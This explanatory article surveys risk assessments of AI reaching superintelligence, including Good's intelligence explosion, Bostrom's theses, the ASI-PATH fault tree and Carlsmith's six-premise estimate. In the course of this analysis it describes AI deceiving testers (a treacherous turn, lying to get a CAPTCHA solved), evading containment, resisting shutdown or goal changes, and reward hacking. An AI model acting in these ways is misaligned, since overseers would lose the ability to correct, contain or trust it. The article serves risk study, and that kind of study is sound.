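# Risk assessments of the path from human-level AI to superintelligence

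## What is being assessed: superintelligence, existential catastrophe and risk

Risk assessments of superintelligence examine how artificial intelligence (AI) might advance from roughly human ability to abilities far beyond it, how that could lead to a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers, and how likely such a catastrophe is. Philosophers, risk analysts, forecasters and AI companies have produced these assessments, and their answers differ enormously, partly because they disagree about what AI will be able to do and how it will behave, and partly because they use the same words for different things.

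### From human-level AI to superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI about as capable as a typical person at most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means an AI far more capable than people in nearly every domain. A program that beats every human at Go is neither, because it can only play Go. Definitions of ASI differ in how much capability they require. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) defines an ASI as significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects, while *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), requires it to outperform large groups of human experts. Neither definition implies omnipotence, since physics and the theory of computation limit any machine.

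The step from AGI to ASI gets assessments of its own largely because of an argument by the mathematician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones again, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control, a condition that later quotations often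 drop.

Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine in the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but that is weak evidence against the loop itself. Researchers now call that loop recursive self-improvement. AI helps to build better AI, which then helps to build still better AI. If the loop runs fast, the takeoff (the period in which AI goes from about human level to superintelligence) could be short, leaving people little time to notice a fault in one generation of systems before the next arrives. Tests on the weaker systems might also reveal little about the stronger ones.

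"Unquestionably" was too strong. A machine that is better than people at research produces an intelligence explosion only if its ability grows faster than the difficulty of the next improvement. Genewein and colleagues describe these accelerating and decelerating forces. They expect growth to level off eventually at some limit, but concede that nobody knows where that limit lies. Barrett and Baum cite other researchers who doubt that humans could ever build a machine capable of starting this cycle of self-improvement.

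### Why greater ability is not enough

An AI can exceed human ability without being dangerous, as a chess program that no human can beat does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review whose expert advisory panel was nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, lists three conditions that must all hold for ability to lead to harm. The AI must have the capabilities to undermine human control, it must have a propensity to use them that way, and people must have deployed it somewhere that gives it the opportunity. For example, a system with access to cloud computing could copy itself to new machines in a way that a customer-service chatbot could not.

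The propensity may come from a person who instructs the AI to do harm. The more common worry is misalignment, in which an AI pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. Bengio and colleagues give two ways it can arise. First, developers may reward a stand-in for what they want. In one study, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers more accurate. Second, the AI may learn the wrong goal from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

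A missed coin does no damage, but the argument that a similar error could be lethal in a superintelligence rests on two theses from the philosopher Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, so a very intelligent machine need not be wise or kind. The instrumental convergence thesis is that a few intermediate aims help with almost any final goal, so agents with very different goals have reason to pursue the same intermediate aims.

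Bostrom gives the example of an AI whose only final goal is to calculate the digits of pi. It has a reason to avoid shutdown, which would stop the calculation, and to resist changes to its goal, which would make its future self work on something else. It also has a reason to seek more computers, better algorithms and better technology for building computers, because these would let it calculate more digits. None of this requires fear, malice or a survival instinct. The AI would treat humans as a possible threat and a source of physical resources. A modest goal doesn't remove the problem. An AI with the task of making 32 paperclips could keep gathering resources to recheck that it had made 32, as long as checking didn't require giving up anything it cared about.

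The orthogonality thesis covers only which minds are possible, so it cannot be used to predict which ones companies will build. Bostrom also allows for exceptions to instrumental convergence. An agent might change its own goals to win the trust of partners, and one with powerful rivals or poor technology might lose more than it gains by grabbing resources. He therefore concludes only that people "cannot blithely assume" that a superintelligence with an odd goal would leave human interests alone.

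In *Instrumental Convergence?*, a reply to Bostrom, the philosopher Gallow used decision theory to test the thesis, assuming that an agent's desires are drawn at random. Gallow found biases, including one towards choices that leave less to chance and one towards keeping one's present desires. But a bias only makes a choice more likely, and how much more likely matters. Training also shapes the goals of real AI systems, for better or worse, so a random draw is a poor model of them. The two theses describe a mechanism by which a misaligned superintelligence could do enormous harm, but the probability of that harm has to be estimated on other grounds.

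### Losing control and losing the future

A misaligned AI that people can overrule can cause at most a limited disaster. This is why the concept of a decisive strategic advantage matters. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* uses the term for a lead in technology and other assets large enough for "complete world domination" (quoted in Barrett and Baum). Either an AI or people who command one could hold this advantage. An AI could cause a catastrophe without so large a lead, however, since it could wreck civilisation and destroy itself in the same attack.

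Loss of control is the wider concept, a state in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems. Official definitions of it differ. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for cases where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), covers the risks that arise when humans lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and does not require the loss to be lasting. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes both cases where people passively cede control and cases where AI systems actively undermine it.

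Misalignment can also occur without loss of control. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that an AI that robustly pursues its developers' objectives stays controllable, but good enough safeguards might also keep a misaligned one under control.

Whether losing control is in itself a catastrophe is a moral question, and assessors answer it differently. Barrett and Baum assume in their model, without endorsing the view, that it is not, because an ASI could dominate the world and still treat humanity well. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) says that a permanent loss of control will not always mean extinction, but will probably leave people unable to escape a future worse than the one they could have had.

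An existential catastrophe is either human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) divides such catastrophes into extinction and three kinds that humanity survives: it stagnates permanently before its technology matures, it reaches technological maturity in a dismally and irreparably flawed form, or it reaches maturity in good condition but later ruins its prospects. For AI, the most important survivable case is permanent disempowerment, in which people live on, perhaps even comfortably, but AI systems or a few humans who command them make all the important decisions and nobody can reverse this.

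Extinction and permanent disempowerment both count as existential catastrophes because either would deprive humanity of the future it could have had. Bostrom borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. Most people see the biggest difference between peace and the 99% war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because only the war with no survivors prevents all later human history. A war could therefore kill most of humanity without being an existential catastrophe, if the survivors rebuilt.

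In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) finds it "not completely clear" what existential catastrophe amounts to, and examines whether to define it by lost potential or by lost expected value. Definitions also differ on whose loss counts. Bostrom's concerns intelligent life that originates on Earth, whereas Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, follows Toby Ord in defining it in terms of humanity. If an ASI killed every human and then built a thriving machine civilisation, that would clearly be an existential catastrophe under Ord's definition. The verdict under Bostrom's would depend on how good the machine civilisation was, because Earth-originating intelligence would have survived.

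These choices can change an estimate sixteenfold even when the underlying beliefs are the same, as an invented example shows. Suppose two forecasters both think there is a 2% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, with half of that chance falling before 2050, and a further 6% chance that it permanently disempowers humanity by 2100. If asked for "the risk from AI", one might give the chance of extinction by 2050, which is 1%, and the other the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100, which is 8%. If both also think that ASI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2100 and that there is no danger without it, then their conditional probability of existential catastrophe by 2100, given that ASI arrives by then, is 16%.

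### What a risk assessment contains

"Risk" is also ambiguous. Kasirzadeh distinguishes four uses: an unwanted event, the cause of one, its probability, and its probability multiplied by the loss it causes. If a chatbot has a 1% chance of giving wrong medical advice and the average liability claim is $500,000, the risk in the fourth sense is $5,000 per consultation.

A full assessment needs scenarios that set out what could go wrong and through what sequence of events. For each scenario, it needs a likelihood and a judgement of severity, which covers how many people would be affected and how badly. It should also state how confident the assessor is in each of these parts. A lot of work on AI risk supplies only one or two of these elements. For example, an expert may give a percentage without a worked-out scenario behind it. Other work maps pathways without giving numbers, which can still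 show where a safeguard would help.

Even the severity of extinction depends on ethics. Bostrom assumes that a life has the same value whenever it occurs and whether or not the person already exists. On that view, if Earth can support a billion people for another billion years, at least 10<sup>16</sup> lives of normal length are at stake, and cutting the risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. Someone who gives less weight to people not yet born will reach a far smaller figure, even if they agree with Bostrom on the likelihood of extinction.

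Likelihood is harder to assess. Past events help us estimate how often natural dangers such as asteroid impacts occur, and humanity's survival over hundreds of thousands of years is evidence that they seldom wipe out a species like ours. There is no comparable record for superintelligence because nobody has built one, and nobody could observe human extinction repeatedly to calculate how often it happens. The probabilities in this field are therefore credences, degrees of belief that a reasonable person might hold on the available evidence, rather than frequencies.

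Laboratory experiments narrow the gap only somewhat. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 recent studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, including strategic deception and the ability to replicate autonomously. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible" on that evidence. They stress that the phrase describes the strength and direction of the evidence, not a probability. The systems studied date from mid-2025 or earlier. None of the studies gave strong grounds for expecting the same behaviour in real deployment. For the most dangerous properties, such grounds may be impossible to obtain, because running a realistic test would be irresponsible.

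The analysis may also be wrong, and with rare, extreme events this can dominate everything else. Bostrom's point is easiest to see in symbols. If X is the catastrophe, then

P(X) = P(X | analysis sound) × P(analysis sound) + P(X | analysis flawed) × P(analysis flawed).

Suppose an analysis puts the chance of X at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the analysis contains a serious mistake, and a 10% chance of X if it does. The overall probability is then about one in a thousand, a thousand times the original figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of error. Allowing for error can also lower an estimate, and should do so when an argument implies that catastrophe is nearly certain.

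### The main families of pathway

The scenarios themselves fall into a few broad families:

- In a misaligned takeover, AI systems with goals that nobody intended gain enough power to stop people from correcting them.
- In deliberate misuse, people use AI to cause mass harm, for instance by getting its help with a biological weapon.
- In a seizure of power, a small group uses AI that obeys it to take control of a country or the world and to keep it.
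- In war, AI weapons or the race to build stronger AI bring major powers into a conflict that destroys civilisation or leaves it unable to recover.
- In a gradual loss of influence, people hand over one decision after another to AI systems until they can no longer take them back, although no machine ever attacked anyone.

Most of the classic literature is about takeover, which it describes as a sudden event. Ord even includes a single decisive moment in his definition of an existential catastrophe. Kasirzadeh argues that this leaves out an accumulative route, in which smaller harms from AI weaken institutions, markets and public trust until a moderate shock causes an irreversible collapse. The families also overlap. A war could lead governments to give AI systems control of their weapons, which would make a takeover easier, and a group that seized power with AI might later lose control of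 it. Adding up a separate probability for each family would count such scenarios twice.

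## A fault tree of superintelligence catastrophe

The Artificial Superintelligence Pathways Model (ASI-PATH) covers only one of these families, misaligned takeover, and only when the superintelligence arises through recursive self-improvement. Barrett and Baum, risk analysts at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, released it as a preprint in 2016 and in a journal in 2017. They turned an argument that philosophers and AI researchers had made in prose into a fault tree, a diagram that traces an unwanted outcome back to the combinations of events that could cause it. Engineers had long used fault trees to study accidents at nuclear power plants.

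### From a scenario to a tree

The scenario behind the model has five steps. People build a "seed AI", meaning an AI that can improve its own hardware or software. The seed AI improves itself, starting a takeoff of successively more intelligent AIs. The takeoff produces one or more ASIs, which gain a decisive strategic advantage over humanity. Finally, the ASIs use that advantage to cause a major global catastrophe, such as human extinction.

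A fault tree starts from the end of such a story. The catastrophe, or "top event", sits at the top, and two branches lead down from it. In one, an ASI gains a decisive strategic advantage. In the other, it acts unsafely once it has that advantage. The catastrophe requires both, and each branch in turn requires three conditions. For an ASI to gain the advantage:

- Takeoff must be possible, which some researchers doubt.
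- Someone must build a seed AI.
- Containment must fail. Containment covers every measure that keeps an AI from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, from stopping self-improvement early to cutting a finished ASI off from the outside world.

For the ASI to act unsafely:

- Human attempts to give it safe goals must fail.
- The AI must not make its own goals safe. Some writers have suggested that a sufficiently intelligent mind would become cooperative for reasons of game theory, while others, including Bostrom, expect catastrophe unless people work hard to prevent it.
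- Nothing must deter the ASI. Bostrom argues that nobody could deter an ASI with a decisive strategic advantage, in which case this condition always holds.

If any of the six conditions is false, this kind of catastrophe cannot happen. People can therefore intervene in six places, but success at one of them would not prevent a war or a human seizure of power, which the tree does not cover.

### Seed AIs, takeoff and unsafe goals

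Lower layers of the tree break some of the conditions down further. A seed AI could be an AGI, a partial copy of the human brain or some other new design. It could also be a specialist that is worse than people at most things but excellent at coding and AI research, so a takeoff could start before anyone had built an AGI. Any one of these types is enough. The main alternative, whole brain emulation, requires three stages to succeed. Researchers would have to scan a brain in enough detail, translate the scan into a digital model and run the model on a computer.

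Containment has two lines of defence. Takeoff limits stop an AI from improving itself all the way to superintelligence, and superintelligence containment restrains an ASI that already exists. Barrett and Baum first write that containment fails if either line fails, but in the next sentence they write that an ASI gains its advantage if takeoff happens and nothing contains the result. Only the second version fits their definition of containment. If each line independently has a 50% chance of failing, the first version gives a 75% chance that containment fails, and the second gives 25%.

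A takeoff may be hard, meaning too fast for people to intervene, or soft, meaning slow enough that they can. In a hard takeoff, people have to rely on the safety measures they built in beforehand. More hardware, faster hardware or better software could drive either kind of takeoff. An early seed AI would run on poorer hardware, which would probably make takeoff slower and easier to contain, but its designers would have less time to learn how to make it safe. Even good containment might not hold an ASI, which could persuade its keepers to release it, act through a channel its designers had overlooked, or pretend to malfunction so that someone switched the containment off. Some developers might not use containment at all, perhaps because they wanted their ASI to win.

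Barrett and Baum say there was no consensus on safe goals to model, so they drew this part of the tree in two ways. One version sorts attempts to make the AI's goals safe into three approaches: proving mathematically before launch that the goals will be safe, steering them with reward and punishment during takeoff, and anything else. Each approach could fail because nobody tried it, the theory was wrong, the code had an error, an adversary interfered, or something else went wrong. Each failure could occur before or during takeoff, which makes 30 endpoints (3 × 5 × 2).

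The other version lists specific safety measures. Designers could give the seed AI safe goals, make its goals stable under self-improvement, keep it open to correction during takeoff, or take some further measure. Barrett and Baum put an "AND/OR?" gate at this point because nobody knew whether one of these measures would be enough or all four would be needed. If any one is enough, goal safety fails only when all four fail, so the gate should be an AND. If all four are needed, goal safety fails when any one of them fails, so the gate should be an OR.

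Suppose each of the four measures independently has a 30% chance of failing. Goal safety then has a 0.8% chance of failing under an AND gate, where all four must fail, and a 76% chance under an OR gate, where one failure is enough. An analyst who thought the two gates equally likely would estimate about 38%. Refining the four 30% estimates would not close the gap between 0.8% and 76%, so the question marks on these gates may be the most useful part of the diagram.

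The tree also includes five decision nodes, which represent actions people can choose to take: setting up boards to review risky research, encouraging safety research, enhancing human abilities (for example with brain-computer interfaces), confining AIs, and using some AIs to stop others from gaining a decisive advantage. Arrows connect each intervention to the events it might make less likely. A review board has a separate arrow to each type of seed AI because it might easily spot a large brain-inspired project but miss an AI that emerged from existing computer networks. Review boards would also struggle with secret projects and with research in other countries. Enhancement could backfire if the enhanced humans built an unsafe ASI themselves.

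### The arithmetic of AND and OR

ASI-PATH has no probabilities. Each event is simply true or false, because Barrett and Baum thought that rigorous numbers would need a great deal more research. The gates do determine how to combine such numbers, however. If n events are independent and have probabilities p<sub>1</sub> to p<sub>n</sub>, then

AND gate: P = p<sub>1</sub> × p<sub>2</sub> × … × p<sub>n</sub>

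OR gate: P = 1 − (1 − p<sub>1</sub>) × (1 − p<sub>2</sub>) × … × (1 − p<sub>n</sub>)

The six main conditions are connected by AND gates, so a catastrophe requires all six. If each has a probability of 0.5, the chance of catastrophe is about 2%. At 0.8 each it is 26%, and at 0.9 each it is 53%. Someone can therefore think each condition is likely and still think the catastrophe is unlikely, and modest changes in the input probabilities change the result a lot.

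These figures assume that the six conditions are independent, which is hard to defend. A fierce race between AI developers, for example, would make them more likely to build a seed AI, skimp on containment and botch the AI's goals. If the chance of a race is 50%, and each of those three conditions has a probability of 0.9 with a race and 0.1 without one, each still has an overall probability of 0.5. But the chance that all three hold is 36.5% instead of 12.5%. If the other three conditions stay independent at 0.5, the chance of catastrophe rises from 1.6% to 4.6%. If all six depended on the race in the same way, it would be 27%.

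An assessor who asked six specialists about one condition each and multiplied their answers would miss the effect of a shared cause, which makes the conditions more likely to hold together. Assessors can account for this by estimating each condition on the assumption that the earlier ones hold, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith did in a six-step estimate. At an OR gate, a shared cause lowers the overall probability instead. Two independent routes to disaster with a 50% chance each give a 75% chance of at least one, but if they always occur together, the chance is only 50%.

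Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply the same reasoning to safeguards. If ten techniques each have a 10% chance of failing and their failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If they always fail together, it is still 10%. Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for making AI safe against seven general ways of failing, and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of them. For example, several techniques could be undermined at once by developers who won't accept any loss of performance for safety, or by an AI that learned early in its development to feign good behaviour. The analysis is theoretical and contains no measured correlations, but it gives a reason to distrust any small probability that comes from multiplying the failure probabilities of many safeguards. In ASI-PATH, an AI that could deceive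 its testers might defeat both containment and the attempt to correct its goals.

### Numbers from two opposed experts

Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017) made the first attempt to put numbers on the tree, in the same year it was published. Their paper, *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, used a dispute between Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. For convenience, they assigned a probability of 1 to each of three conditions, namely that takeoff is possible, that someone builds a seed AI and that nothing deters the resulting ASI. Bostrom and Goertzel disagree about the remaining conditions.

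On containment, Bostrom warns of a "treacherous turn", in which a weak AI works out that people would reprogram it if they knew its real aims, so it behaves well until it is strong enough to take over. Goertzel thinks sustained lying would be too complicated for an AI below human level, which would show its bad values before it learned to hide them. Baum and colleagues named this the "sordid stumble".

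Bostrom and Goertzel also differ on how hard it is to give an AI human values. Bostrom argues that a simple goal, such as calculating the digits of pi, is easier to build in than anything resembling human values. Goertzel thinks the task is difficult but not extraordinarily so, since AI systems keep getting better at learning complicated things. Bostrom also expects an AI to protect the goals it already has, whereas Goertzel suggests that nearly all superintelligent minds might converge on universal values such as joy, growth and choice. Goertzel concedes that those values could be abstract enough to allow a lot that people would find abhorrent.

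Baum and colleagues translated each position into a probability, then weighted the two probabilities by how convincing they found the arguments. The last column below shows the weighted averages.

| Condition | Bostrom's view | Goertzel's view | Weight on Bostrom | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.51 |
| Human attempts at safe goals fail | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.3 | 0.55 |
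| The AI does not make its own goals safe | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.905 |
| All three hold (catastrophe) | 0.51 | 0.10 | | 0.25 |

Neither Bostrom nor Goertzel supplied these figures. The two overall estimates differ by a factor of five. The largest contributor to that gap is the difficulty of giving an AI safe goals, for which the estimates differ by a factor of 2.25.

Equal weights on every question give 26%, but this calculation also assumes that the three disputes are independent, so that Bostrom might be right about one and Goertzel about the next. If one of them understands AI better in general and is right about all three, the correct average is halfway between 51% and 10%, or about 31%.

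Baum and colleagues say they made the estimates with little effort, as an illustration rather than a forecast. They thought the true probability that someone builds a seed AI was far below 1, which would lower the result. At 50%, for instance, the 25% would become 13%. Both experts could also be wrong, and allowing for other views could put the result almost anywhere between 0 and 1.

Baum and colleagues put 90% on the sordid stumble partly because the AI systems of 2017 were "nowhere near capable of outwitting humans with a web of lies". *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models* (Baum, 2024) describes a language model that got a worker to solve a CAPTCHA (a test meant to keep bots out) by claiming to be a person with impaired vision. In a separate experiment built around a deception game, more advanced models did better. People did notice these lies, as Goertzel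 would predict, but this reason for the 90% weight no longer holds. Still, an even split on this question would raise the total only from 25% to 27%, because Baum and colleagues assumed that the two views differ by just ten percentage points on containment.

The exercise is more useful for comparing safeguards. Confining an AI, for example by keeping it off the internet in a room that blocks radio signals, should make containment less likely to fail, but it could also deprive the AI of the contact with people from which it might learn human values. On Goertzel's numbers, cutting the chance of containment failure from 0.5 to 0.4 would not reduce the overall risk if it raised the chance of unsafe goals from 0.4 to 0.5, because their product stays the same. Bostrom has favoured strict isolation and Goertzel an open project, so each concentrates on a different one of these two probabilities.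 Baum and colleagues did not estimate the size of this trade-off.

### A map of the wider disagreement

A later project tried to cover far more of the debate. Its summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), maps the main hypotheses about catastrophic AI risk and the links between them. The map extends an earlier diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah. It starts with analogies and general beliefs about intelligence, then covers possible routes to advanced AI, the speed of takeoff and the effects of safety research, and ends with several kinds of failure.

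The map is a network that shows shared causes. An arrow from one hypothesis to another means that learning about the first should change one's estimate of the second. In Cottier, Eth and Martin's *Modeling Failure Modes of High-Level Machine Intelligence*, one of the project's online posts, rapid progress after the arrival of advanced AI leaves people less time to catch and correct a misaligned system. Fast economic growth after that point also tends to widen the lead of the front-running project, which makes a decisive strategic advantage more likely. In ASI-PATH these effects would belong to different branches, and simple multiplication would treat them as unrelated.

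Cottier and colleagues also include catastrophes in which nobody gains a decisive strategic advantage. Many AI systems might pursue poor stand-ins for what people want until civilisation has gone irreversibly off course. Misaligned systems that seek influence might collectively take power. Competition between people might also destroy most of what they value, even though no AI is misaligned and each does what its user asks. The map also includes catastrophes in which malicious people or a misaligned AI hold a decisive advantage.

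Cottier and colleagues set the upper bound for a decisive lead at a project that accounts for more than half of the world's economic output. They think a much smaller lead might be enough, since historical figures have taken over countries through political manipulation without first outgrowing them economically. They also say that their model's logic is too black-and-white, and that it ignores recovery from a temporary loss of control and leaves out worlds where some AI systems are aligned and others are not.

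The project did not produce an overall probability. Manheim explains in *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks* that the team held off from asking experts for numbers because a date for the arrival of advanced AI is of little use if respondents mean different things by the term. The team began instead with an exercise in which people sort cards with technical terms into groups and explain their choices. Manheim also proposed including "meta-uncertainties", such as the unreliability of long-term forecasts and the possibility that the map itself is wrong. This extends the idea behind the "AND/OR?" gate from a single junction to the whole model. Martin, Chrisman and Englander (2023) later built a quantitative model around Carlsmith's estimate in *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*.

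### The tree and the AI of 2026

Nobody has launched a seed AI of the kind Barrett and Baum describe, and AI development no longer seems likely to produce one. Companies train one model after another, use existing models to help build the next, and give large numbers of people access to them. Recursive self-improvement is still a concern, and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists it among the feared pathways. But the process now involves whole companies, with their staff, chips and budgets, and has no obvious starting point. The event "someone builds a seed AI" is therefore hard to date or even recognise, which makes it harder to separate safety measures taken before takeoff from those taken during it.

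The tree describes a single attempt, but in a succession of models, any one could meet all the conditions. Ten independent systems with a 2% chance each would give an 18% chance of at least one catastrophe. Real systems are not independent, since they have similar training methods and takeoff is possible either for all of them or for none. Developers can also learn from one model's failures before they train the next, which a tree without a time axis cannot represent.

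Baum's 2024 paper already used a looser structure than ASI-PATH. It defines the risk as the probability that AI systems are able to take over, multiplied by the probability of catastrophe if they are. The first factor depends on six capabilities: intelligence amplification (which includes recursive self-improvement), strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Self-improvement is therefore one possible contributor, whereas every route in ASI-PATH requires it. The structure covers both a single system that takes over rapidly and a network of systems that people gradually entrust with the economy. Baum concluded that the language models of the time fell well short of what a takeover might require, but added that it would be much more worrying if existing models were doing most of the cutting-edge work on new ones. Models have improved so much since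 then that his conclusion is of little use for judging current systems.

Parts of the tree have held up better. Steering an AI's goals with reward and punishment resembles reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which human judgements of a model's answers guide its further training. Dung and Mai describe this technique as a default ingredient in many language models. The other main approach in Barrett and Baum's diagram, proving mathematically that an AI is safe, is still a research goal because, as Dung and Mai also note, such proofs are difficult for neural networks.

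Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, object to estimating all AI risk by multiplying a single set of factors, because different pathways need different conditions and people can do severe harm with an AI that has little autonomy. They also treat failure to recover from a catastrophe as a separate step, which ASI-PATH lacks. Blocking an essential step in one pathway reduces the risk from that pathway, but others may stay open.

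Sienicki and Sienicki also count permanent disempowerment as an existential outcome, whereas ASI-PATH does not treat losing control as a catastrophe in itself. This choice greatly affects the estimates. If any ASI with a decisive strategic advantage counts as a catastrophe, the branch about unsafe actions drops out because the ASI's goals no longer matter. With the other assumptions of Baum and colleagues unchanged, the probability of catastrophe is then the probability that containment fails, which is 60% on Bostrom's view and 50% on Goertzel's. Almost all of their fivefold disagreement was about how an ASI would treat people once it was in charge.

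## Carlsmith's six-step estimate of the risk from power-seeking AI

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) quantifies a version of the argument that, unlike ASI-PATH, does not require a seed AI, an ASI or a decisive strategic advantage. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then working at the foundation Open Philanthropy, considered many AI systems that might each fall short of superintelligence but could together take power away from people. Humans hold this kind of collective power over chimpanzees, who have no say in how the world is run even though no single human rules it. Carlsmith estimated a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070, and in May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%.

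The estimate covers only misaligned AI systems that seek power. Power here means anything that helps with a wide range of goals, such as money, computers or political influence. Carlsmith concentrates on power because an AI that seeks it will resist correction, unlike nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not work against the people cleaning it.

### The six premises

The probability of each premise assumes that all the earlier ones are true.

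Carlsmith's first premise is that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build what he calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. Such a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans using a model of the world good enough to predict what it could do with more power. It could be specialized, so it need not be an AGI. Carlsmith gave this premise a 65% probability, drawing on forecasts by colleagues and others.

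The estimate also requires strong incentives to build APS systems, a step to which Carlsmith assigned a probability of 80%. Running a business or a series of experiments requires choosing actions for their likely results, as a planning system does. Developers might also end up with planning systems because they are the cheapest to train, even if nobody wanted the planning. Similarly, if flammable wood makes the cheapest tables, manufacturers have an incentive to make flammable tables. Carlsmith had doubts partly because people have often been wrong in claiming that a machine would need a particular human ability to do a human task. Collections of narrow systems might do most of the tasks without together forming a system that plans.

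The premise about alignment difficulty (40%) is that APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways after deployment are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive enough to deploy. Misalignment could come from flawed rewards or wrongly learned goals. For example, an AI rewarded for hitting green blocks along a boat race course learned to drive in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly. In one simulation of evolution, creatures that hid from predators among trees became so attached to the trees that, once past reproductive age, they starved rather than leave.

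Testing may not reveal such faults. In another evolution experiment, the computer scientist Charles Ofria tested mutant digital organisms in an isolated environment and deleted those that replicated faster than their parents. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and pause their replication until it was over. An APS system could do something similar on purpose. But developers can also limit a system's abilities, give it short-term goals and control the situations it meets. Carlsmith thought it would be very difficult to build an APS system that would never seek power, whatever the circumstances. He was much less sure how hard it would be to build one that behaves well in the circumstances it meets, which is all that safety in practice requires.

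The next step is that deployed systems seek power in ways that together cause more than $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith gives this a 65% chance if the earlier steps hold. To explain why anyone would deploy such systems, he imagines scientists who engineer chimpanzees cleverer than people. The chimpanzees can design vaccines and win elections for their users, and will do so in return for food and entertainment. In a pandemic or a close election someone would use them, and those who refused would fall behind. With many developers, some will be less careful than others, and Carlsmith was pessimistic about international coordination. But he expected smaller incidents to come first, and developers have strong reasons to avoid damage on that scale.

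Carlsmith gives a 40% probability to the next premise, that nearly all of humanity permanently loses power as a result. An AI that seeks power would still have to overcome opposition from humans and perhaps from other AI systems. After a bad enough incident, governments might ban whole classes of AI, much as people have held back from human cloning. But a trillion dollars of damage would already have shown that the world's safeguards were weak. AI systems might also have learned the wrong lesson from earlier incidents. For example, punishing an AI for lying may only teach it to avoid lies that people can detect, so visible misbehaviour could become rarer as systems became more dangerous.

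The last step is that this loss of power would be an existential catastrophe (95%). Carlsmith allows that sharing power with AI systems may one day be the right choice, but he objects to AI systems forcing that choice on people.

### What drives the total

The product of Carlsmith's six probabilities is 5.1%. The last column below shows what the product would be if one premise were certain and the other five probabilities were unchanged.

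| Premise | Probability | Running product | Total if this premise were certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 65% | 7.9% |
| Incentives | 80% | 52% | 6.4% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 20.8% | 12.8% |
| Trillion-dollar failures | 65% | 13.5% | 7.9% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% | 12.8% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 5.4% |

Only the probabilities for alignment difficulty and disempowerment are low enough to double, and doubling either would double the total. Raising alignment difficulty to 80%, for example, gives 10.3%. Timelines matter less. Taking it as given that APS systems will be possible raises the total to about 8%, and also taking the incentives as given raises it to about 10%. The estimate is therefore as low as 5% mainly because Carlsmith judges that safe systems may not be so hard to build and that people could probably recover from a very costly failure.

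Carlsmith's note on the 2022 revision gives a new total but no new figures for the premises. Many combinations could account for it. For example, 90% for timelines and 60% for alignment difficulty would give 10.7%. He never claimed much precision. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he was thinking about.

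### Twelve reviewers and a panel of forecasters

Open Philanthropy asked outsiders to review the draft and published twelve of the reviews, with each reviewer's probabilities. Their overall estimates range from 0.00002%, from the philosopher David Thorstad, to more than 77%, from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Seven reviewers gave estimates below 5% and five gave estimates above it, with a median of about 3%. Open Philanthropy picked the reviewers, so the median does not measure expert opinion.

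Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* describes a later exercise with superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting contests. The company Good Judgment had 21 of them review his original report, discuss it and update their forecasts in May 2023. The table compares their median forecasts with Carlsmith's figures and those of four reviewers: Thorstad, Leopold Aschenbrenner, Daniel Kokotajlo and the philosopher David Wallace.

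| | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | Trillion-dollar failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
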